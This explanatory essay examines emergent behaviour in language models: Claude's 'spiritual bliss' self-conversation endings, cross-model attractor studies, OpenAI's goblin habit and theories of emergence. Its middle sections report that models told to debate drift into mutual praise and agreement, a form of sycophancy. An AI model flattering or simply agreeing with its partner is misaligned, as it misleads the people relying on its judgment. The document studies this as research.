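Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them an open-ended instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, they soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other lavishly and used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. The copies borrowed from Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never mentioned supernatural beings.

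The figure of 90 to 100 per cent refers to the topic early in the conversations, but some accounts apply it to how they end. For example, the online essay *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* says that about 100 per cent of the conversations end on spiritual themes, whereas Anthropic says only that "most" do.

Word counts from 200 conversations show a uniform vocabulary. Every conversation contained the word "consciousness", which appeared 96 times on average, or about three times per turn, and all but one contained "eternal". Emoji use varied more. The most widespread emoji appeared in about two-thirds of conversations, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji, about nine-tenths of the total across all 200 conversations.

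The ending also depended on the rule that the copies had to keep replying. When they could stop at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically had not reached the spiritual stage. The main experiment continued long after that point.

An attractor should draw in conversations from many different starting points, but these all started in much the same way. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's automated safety tests, in which another model gave Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 per cent of these interactions reached the same spiritual state within 50 turns, including one that began with plans for a criminal network on the darknet and ended with phrases from Zen Buddhism. The state therefore attracts some conversations that start very differently, though most did not reach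 it within that limit. A stricter test would be whether a conversation returns to the state after someone changes the subject, but Anthropic did not report this.

Anthropic says the behaviour emerged "without intentional training". That rules out deliberate training for it, but training for other qualities, such as warmth or curiosity, could still have produced it as a side effect. Anthropic also showed the transcripts to Opus 4, whose responses expressed surprise and described the exchanges as joyful. These responses are more output from the same model, so they are weak evidence about the cause.

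### How the ending changed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares several generations of Claude. Each model talked to itself in 200 conversations of 30 turns, each starting with a variant of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations with itself, but in fewer than 5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50 per cent), and Opus 4.6 most often discussed how far the exchange was a performance (46 per cent). Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, usually about its own experience.

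The endings changed as well:

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular discussion of being unable to stop | 55% |

The bliss ending did not appear in models from the 4.5 generation onward, and chance cannot explain its absence. A model that produces no such endings in 200 conversations probably has a true rate below 1.5 per cent, whereas Opus 4.1's rate was 32 per cent, with a sampling error of about 6 percentage points either way.

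The 32 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the 2025 results, partly because the definition of bliss changed. The bliss state included silence in 2025, but in 2026 Anthropic described the bliss ending as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and listed exchanges of blank space as a different ending. Some of Opus 4.1's conversations may therefore have passed through a spiritual stage and ended in another category.

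Conversations between later models lost the spiritual content but still ended in repetition. Some began with a small shared task, which the models abandoned within a few turns. In one, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then kept saying goodbye, each promising to let the other have the last word. Mythos Preview also tends to end conversations with human users earlier than the users expect. An option to leave would have prevented the loop of goodbyes if either copy had used it, so this ending too may depend on the rule that the models must continue.

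Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 (June) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September) have no section on self-talk. The September card reports on "spiritual behaviour", such as unprompted prayers or mantras, in automated tests with set scenarios, and finds no meaningful difference between recent models. Mythos Preview had shown less of this behaviour than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic generally welcomed that reduction but worried that training might have suppressed expressions relevant to the model's welfare.

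### Do other models have endings of their own?

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for characteristic conversation endings in models from several companies. They had two copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on each of 20 topics, such as free college and the death penalty. The copies received opposing positions, with reasons to support them.

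The researchers converted each message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. A model's endpoints are the resulting embeddings of its final messages. If a model has its own characteristic ending, its endpoints should lie close together and far from those of other models.

Every model had a separation score above 1, which Ko and Geiping interpret as a sign of separate regions. However, the score cannot be lower than 1. Let W(A) be the spread of model A's endpoints, meaning their average squared distance from their centre, and let D be the distance between the centres of models A and B. The average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B is

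W(A) + W(B) + D²

The score divides this by W(A), using the rival B that gives the lowest result:

score = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2 because the model nearest to them, Gemini Flash, had a much narrower spread.

Ko and Geiping's appendix contains more informative measures. The centre ratio is the average squared distance from the model's centre to the nearest rival's endpoints, divided by the average squared distance to the model's own endpoints. A value below 1 means the rival's endpoints are closer. The F-ratio is the variance among the models' centres divided by the model's own spread. The last column gives the spread across topics at the final turn divided by the spread at the first.

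| Model | Centre ratio | F-ratio | Final spread ÷ first spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 3.08 | 4.10 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1.39 | 2.14 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.05 | 2.06 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku | 1.31 | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.81 | 0.77 | 1.31 |
| Claude Opus | 0.84 | 0.51 | 2.59 |

The centre ratio is below 1 for four models and the F-ratio is below 1 for five, so most of the regions are broad. Regions with low ratios can still be separate, because each spread adds up variation in all 384 dimensions and two sets of endpoints can differ clearly in just a few of them. When Ko and Geiping kept only the two directions in which the models' self-talk varied most, every F-ratio was above 5. A test that shuffled the model labels also showed that grouping by model was weak but not due to chance.

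Models still ended in different regions when both copies had a neutral role instead of opposing positions. The researchers also repeated some of the debates with three random seeds. The runs ended in similar regions, though the researchers judged this from a plot and reported no measure of the agreement.

The evidence that these regions are attractors is weaker than the evidence that each model has its own ending. An attractor should bring conversations on different topics closer together, but the spread across topics shrank for only three models and grew for the other five. The first-turn spread is also identical to four decimal places for six of the eight models, so the first turn is probably the shared opening statement and not a reply from the model. If so, the models started from the same place by design, and some of their later separation may only reflect their usual writing styles.

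### Unequal influence between partners

Ko and Geiping then paired different models. On average, the distance between the two partners' endpoints was 23.6 per cent smaller than when each model talked to itself. It shrank by 68 per cent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano but grew very slightly for Grok and Gemini Flash.

To find out which partner had moved, the researchers measured each model's pull towards the other. Let a and b be the two models' endpoints in self-talk on a given topic, and let m be the first model's endpoint after talking to the second:

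pull = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

A value of 0 means that the model made no progress along the line from its own usual endpoint to its partner's, and 1 means that it moved the whole way. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average, 0.67, and Claude Haiku the lowest, 0.27. Ko and Geiping conclude that GPT-4.1 nano is easily influenced, but they report results for it with only one other model.

The measure also tends to exaggerate influence. Any chance deviation in a affects both the movement and the line along which the researchers measure it. Even if two copies of one model ignored each other and their endpoints varied at random, each would have an average pull of 0.5. The change in distance between partners does not have this bias, so it is better evidence that models influence each other.

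Haiku's dominance is harder to dismiss as a result of the bias, which makes models with narrow regions look more influential. Haiku's spread is about four times that of Gemini Flash, yet Gemini Flash moved towards Haiku much more than Haiku moved towards Gemini Flash, a difference in pull of 0.48.

Haiku also influenced what its partners wrote. An AI judge scored the messages for traits such as flattery and agreement. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, scoring 0.33 against 0.12 for the next highest, and its partners began to do the same. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that Haiku 4.5's main topic in self-talk was the conversation.

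Models instructed to disagree generally praised and agreed with each other more as their debates went on, whichever models took part. Between the first three turns and the last three, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69, and the share of direct rebuttals fell from 16 to 6 per cent.

### Explaining the change between generations

Any explanation of the bliss ending also has to account for its disappearance. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the phenomenon with games of Chinese whispers played with AI art. As Ko and Geiping summarise Alexander's argument, each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tone, and these small increases compound. In the simplest form of this idea, a tendency that changes by a factor g at each turn has, after n turns, the strength

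starting strength × gⁿ

Over thirty turns, the tendency grows to 4.3 times its initial strength if g = 1.05 and shrinks to about a fifth if g = 0.95. A small change in training could therefore remove the ending completely, just as a small change in temperature can stop a magnet from ordering.

If amplification is responsible, later models should exaggerate their own habits in self-talk. Mythos Preview fits this prediction, since its habit of closing conversations early became an endless discussion of how to close. The growing agreement in the debates fits too. But amplification does not affect every tendency. When Ko and Geiping's models discussed a topic without assigned positions, their opinions settled at different levels rather than becoming steadily more extreme. Amplification also does not explain why Opus 4's positive tone became spiritual.

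The original tendency may have come from the human raters whose choices guide later tuning, since they may prefer warm, agreeable answers. Ko and Geiping note that researchers usually trace sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its partner, to tuning on human feedback. Sycophancy also appears in models tuned on feedback from an AI that follows written principles, so human raters are not its only possible source.

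If this explanation is right, other companies' chatbots should show a similar warmth, which the debates support, and the ending should change when the preferences used in tuning change. Anthropic still paid people to choose between outputs for Mythos Preview, which never reached the bliss ending. So the use of raters alone cannot explain why the generations differ, though a change in what the tuning rewarded could.

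Another proposal comes from *The Void* (2025), in which the blogger Nostalgebraist argues that developers have never fully defined the "assistant" character a chatbot is supposed to play. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text and later tuning. Those patterns would have more influence when there is no human to help and no task to complete. This is consistent with Anthropic's observation that its models drift without an outside objective.

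A more fully defined character should then produce a different ending. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model for which Anthropic made Claude's constitution, a document describing its intended character and values, a large part of training. The bliss ending had already disappeared in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which came out earlier, so the constitution's larger role cannot have caused the initial disappearance, although earlier changes to character training might have. A better-defined character also did not prevent loops. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview's view of itself the most stable and coherent of any Claude model up to then, but its conversations with itself still looped.

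The last explanation is about the network's internal activity. Lu and colleagues (2026), whose work Ko and Geiping summarise, identified an "assistant axis", a direction in a model's internal activity along which its character drifts during long conversations. Drift was especially likely when the model reflected on itself or talked to vulnerable users. If h is the internal activity at a given turn and u is the direction of the axis, the model's position along the axis is

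h · u

If such drift causes the bliss ending, models that talk less about their own nature should reach it less often. Consistent with this, the share of conversations about consciousness fell from 72 per cent for Sonnet 4 to under 5 per cent for Opus 4.6. But half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty about its own experience and none ended in bliss, so self-reflection alone is not enough to produce the ending, at least in newer models. A more direct test would measure the model's position along the axis at every turn, then hold it steady and check whether the spiritual language still appears.

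Amplification could act on a tendency from any of these sources, so more than one explanation may be right. Anthropic saves versions of a model at different stages of training, and self-talk between copies of each version would show when the tendency first appears. If the bliss ending first appears after tuning on people's preferences, that would support the human-rater explanation. If it appears earlier, the training text or earlier tuning would be a more likely source.

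## Whether unplanned behaviour differs in kind from designed behaviour

Nobody trained Claude Opus 4 to end its conversations in spiritual verse, and researchers still disagree about why it did. People who call such behaviour emergent may mean that it was unintended, unpredicted, unexplained or uncontrolled. Evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for the others.

### Four properties behind one word

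A behaviour is unintended if nobody aimed for it through the objective, the architecture, the data or the later tuning. It is unpredicted if nobody forecast it, and unexplained if nobody can say what produces it. It is uncontrolled if nobody can reliably cause, change or stop it.

Nobody intended the three-legged trousers that Kamb and Ganguli's clothing model generated, but their formula predicts the extra leg, and the model's use of small patches late in denoising explains it. Engineers can also influence such faults by changing how much of the image the network can use, as the attention experiments on DiT-XL showed.

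Intended behaviour can also be unexplained. Developers want a chatbot to write a short story on request, but nobody can fully explain how it does so. Holtzman and colleagues doubt that access to every company's models would solve this, because nobody can explain how anything, human or machine, writes a story. Models can also fail to behave as intended. Engineers have designed several architectures to use longer texts, but the resulting models often ignore the distant parts.

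### Weak and strong emergence

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, distinguishes two senses of "emergence". A phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about its parts. It is weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the parts. Gliders in the Game of Life, small patterns that travel across the grid, may surprise someone who has read only the rules, but they follow from the rules and the starting pattern. Bedau instead uses "weak emergence" for a state that can be derived only by simulation, whether or not it surprises anyone.

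Only strong emergence would require new fundamental laws. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of it, consciousness.

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, put the difference into mathematics. A theory, in their account, is a set of possible states and a rule for how they change. Let a be a detailed state, and let Φ be a map that discards most of the detail. A simpler theory emerges from the detailed one if, at least approximately,

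Φ(E_micro(a)) = E_macro(Φ(a))

where E_micro and E_macro are the two rules of change. Updating the detailed state and then simplifying it must give the same result as simplifying first and then updating. The Earth's orbit is an example, since astronomers can predict it from the position and momentum of the planet's centre of mass and ignore its individual particles.

This kind of emergence is weak, because the detailed rule already determines what happens at the larger scale. Strong emergence requires large-scale variables that the detailed state does not determine. Such variables cannot affect a generative model's output, because a program computes that output by ordinary arithmetic from the weights, the input and the random draws. None of the positions below requires a new law or a new kind of cause.

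Carroll and Parola also look for a replacement for surprise, since one person may be surprised by a result that another claims to have expected. They propose using the length of the description that the map Φ needs. The centre of mass has a short formula, but a glider can hardly be defined more briefly than by listing its cells. The same test can be applied to pictures. Average brightness has a short formula, but nobody knows a short formula, in terms of pixels, for "shows a dog". Yet the designers of an image generator want it to produce a dog when the prompt says "dog", so the test, though objective, does not separate unplanned from designed behaviour.

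### Abilities that belong to the whole network

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that the abilities of neural networks are emergent because nobody can derive them from the parts. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the total. No single neuron or layer can recognise a cat. Nobody can derive the activity of particular neurons from the network's abilities either, so Havlík calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible". Training a network is the only way to find out what it will be able to do, and Havlík compares this to Bedau's derivation by simulation.

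This account does not depend on sudden jumps in ability. If developers had only built very large models, nobody would have seen abilities appear as models grew, but the models would still have them. Havlík takes this as a reason to look for emergence in a network's internal dynamics rather than in graphs of performance.

Havlík also points to how sensitive training is. One study found that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as redrawing all the starting weights. But redrawing them often changes little that a user would notice. In experiments by Lukoianov and colleagues, two U-Nets trained from different random starts produced closely matching pictures. Zhao and colleagues, however, found cases in which the random seed determined whether a network could add long numbers, so the sensitivity matters for some abilities and not for others.

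A larger difficulty for the present question is that Havlík's argument, if it succeeds, makes designed and undesigned abilities equally emergent. The network in the example was trained to recognise cats, and Havlík applies the argument to abilities "whether the models are explicitly trained on them or not". This is a coherent use of the word, and *Types and Forms of Emergence* (2005) even has a category of "intentional" emergence, which is predictable.

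Havlík's argument relies only on Bedau's weak emergence, though some of the language goes further, describing emergent phenomena as forming a "new order of existence" with special laws. Havlík also accepts that a network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic.

### Training as a kind of programming

Krakauer and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion. Users of any engineered device can ignore the details of its parts, but people rarely call a device emergent for doing what it was built to do. Extensive training may be another way of building a device. A neural network can approximate almost any function, including arithmetic. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that language might even act as a programming language, with the text supplying the instructions.

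On this view, the case for emergence weakens as the training text contains more information about the world. At the extreme, a network would acquire a separate internal counterpart for every feature of its data, and there would be no simpler description of the network. A sudden improvement would not strengthen the case, since an ordinary program may also do nothing useful until its last component is in place.

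Test scores cannot show whether unplanned behaviour differs in kind from designed behaviour, because an elegant method and a brute-force one can give the same answers. A network that has memorised every sum in a test will score as well as one that has learned to carry digits. Telling them apart requires examining the networks' internal computations.

The comparison with programming is persuasive for abilities that are demonstrated thousands of times in the training data, but less so for side effects. Every bug comes from code that somebody wrote, even though the programmer didn't design the bug. Similarly, training can be the whole cause of a behaviour that nobody chose.

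*Thoughts on emergence* (Chalmers, 1990), a pair of newsgroup posts, compared neural networks with programs in COBOL, a language for business software. A COBOL program behaves in complex ways because a programmer gave it a complex structure. The designer of a neural network specifies only simple units and simple ways of combining them, so complex behaviour seems to arise without anyone designing it. Today's language models fit neither description well. Their designers still specify fairly simple units, but training then adjusts billions of weights individually, and most of the complexity comes from the data. The finished model therefore looks more like the COBOL program than Chalmers's comparison suggests.

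Chalmers also offered a broader definition, under which a property is emergent if it is interesting and was not among the designer's goals. The example is a complex computer system that becomes overloaded at about 35 users, although nobody wrote the number 35 into it. Of the definitions discussed here, only this one directly separates planned from unplanned behaviour, and it does so based on people's aims rather than anything inside the machine.

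### When someone derives the behaviour

Kamb and Ganguli showed that, in small convolutional networks, new images follow mathematically from locality and equivariance. Whether images that can be derived this way still count as emergent depends on the definition of emergence.

If emergence means surprise, behaviour becomes less emergent as people learn more about it. Chalmers accepts this and calls emergence "a psychological property". Bedau defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that can be derived only by simulation, and by that definition only some of what an image model does is emergent. Kamb and Ganguli proved without any simulation that a finished image is a mosaic of training patches. Their formula needs no training, but someone still has to run it through all the denoising steps to find out which mosaic a particular sample of static will become.

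Krakauer and colleagues require a shorter description, and here a derivation can strengthen the case for emergence. The patch formula is not short. With 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels and one patch around each pixel, it adds up 51.2 million terms. The heat equation that Neogi and Iqbal derived for the start of denoising is much shorter. For two-dimensional images whose statistics stay the same under rotation and under swapping black and white, its general form has one extra term:

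rate of change of φ = g₃∇²φ + g₇φ³

Here φ is the rescaled value of a pixel, and the rate is measured as the signal's share of the variance grows. The term ∇²φ measures how far the pixel differs from the average around it. Any other term that these symmetries allow shrinks faster with distance. Doubling the distance scale cuts the relative importance of the largest such term to a quarter. At long distances, two numbers, g₃ and g₇, therefore capture the influence of all 51.2 million patches. This is the kind of compact large-scale theory that physicists mean by emergence, and the derivation justifies it.

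The patch formula is a bigger problem for Havlík, who also holds that no analytical method can unambiguously predict a model's behaviour from its training data. Kamb and Ganguli came very close to doing this, though they had to calibrate the patch width on trained networks. Havlík could fairly answer that these networks were small, or that the formula is not derived from their neurons. But with the second answer he would concede that a network's behaviour can be explained without tracking its neurons.

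Havlík also says that a mechanistic explanation would not remove emergence, because emergence was never mysterious. That is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with an argument that depends on derivations failing.

Novel outputs in other models show why "nobody has derived it" is a poor definition of emergence. Bechara and colleagues found that locality and equivariance were enough to derive the behaviour of models that scramble symbols, but not of models that mask them. It would be odd to call new outputs emergent only in the masking models, and to stop calling them emergent once someone solves the harder problem. Carroll and Parola point out that a result which seems impossible to derive may simply not have been derived yet.

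### When engineers put the behaviour to use

People often begin to use an unplanned behaviour once they know about it. Users of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could get a summary by typing "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") after an article. Holtzman and colleagues write that people discovered this by inspecting the model's output. Someone who types "TL;DR" today plans to get a summary, but the model's weights are the same as they were before anyone noticed the behaviour. Developers later tuned models to follow instructions directly, which made a similar ability a target of training.

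Engineers can also remove a behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that became noticeable with GPT-5.1, whose answers mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures unusually often. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after that model's launch. A "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

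The personality's instructions explained only part of this. A reward signal meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style also gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions grew by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which some of the rewarded answers that mentioned goblins became training examples, and the next round of training made such mentions even more likely.

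OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause and still had the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it in Codex, its coding tool. The post gives no figures for a model trained from the start without the reward, which would be the most direct test of the explanation.

OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who like the goblins. These users deliberately choose a behaviour that the model acquired by accident, and the model's weights are the same whether or not the goblins are wanted. Whether a behaviour is planned therefore cannot depend only on the mechanism that produces it.

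### Intention as a fact about history

A good reply to this argument is that using a behaviour later does not change how it arose. Biologists make a similar distinction. On a common view of biological function, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals to survive. Its thumping sound is a by-product, and remains one even though doctors use it to diagnose disease.

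Since evolution has no designer, people have to choose what to treat as its goal. In Chalmers's 1990 posts, intelligence is emergent if the goal is for genes to replicate or for organisms to survive and reproduce, but not if the goal is to make organisms strong, fast and intelligent. Even with that last goal, evolution produces by-products that selection did not favour. The biologists Gould and Lewontin called these spandrels, after the spaces left over between arches.

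AI developers do have goals, so the choice is less arbitrary for their models. But what the developers wanted can differ from what the training rewarded:

| Behaviour | Did developers want it? | Did training reward it? |
|---|---|---|
| A dog for the prompt "dog" | Yes | Yes |
| New images instead of copies | Yes | No, a perfect score requires copies |
| Goblin metaphors | No | Yes |
| Three-legged trousers | No | No |

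Knowing what training rewarded helps predict how a behaviour will respond to more training. Goblins became more common from one model to the next while the reward remained. The small networks that Bonnaire and colleagues trained generated new faces at first, but produced copies of their training images after enough training. These differences do not match the distinction between planned and unplanned behaviour, because further training removed the new faces even though developers wanted them.

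What developers intend also matters because it affects what they test. A failure in an intended ability usually lowers some test score. According to OpenAI, the goblin references appeared gradually without any such signal, and the first investigation began after users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. An unplanned behaviour can escape notice simply because nobody thought to look for it, even if its mechanism is ordinary. This practical difference between planned and unplanned behaviour shrinks once someone writes a test for the unplanned one.

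### Responsibility for unplanned output

A UK court has considered who is responsible for an unwanted behaviour in early versions of Stable Diffusion, which sometimes put the watermarks of Getty Images or its iStock service on the pictures they generated. Mondaq's *Commentary on the Getty v Stability Judgment* reports that the developer, Stability AI, attributed the watermarks to overfitting, in which a model memorises details of its training data.

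Stability also argued that users controlled the output through their prompts. Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that the court disagreed because Stability had trained the model and controlled which data went into it, including pictures with visible watermarks. Katten's *Getty Images v Stability AI* quotes the court as saying that Stability had "absolute control and/or responsibility" for the training data. This reasoning depends on control, and a developer can control the source of a behaviour it never intended.

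According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the court made a narrow finding of infringement through likely confusion, covering the iStock mark in some 1.x versions and the Getty Images marks in version 2.1. It found no infringement for version 1.6 or the later XL model because there was no evidence that anyone in the UK had used them to generate watermarked images outside the case.
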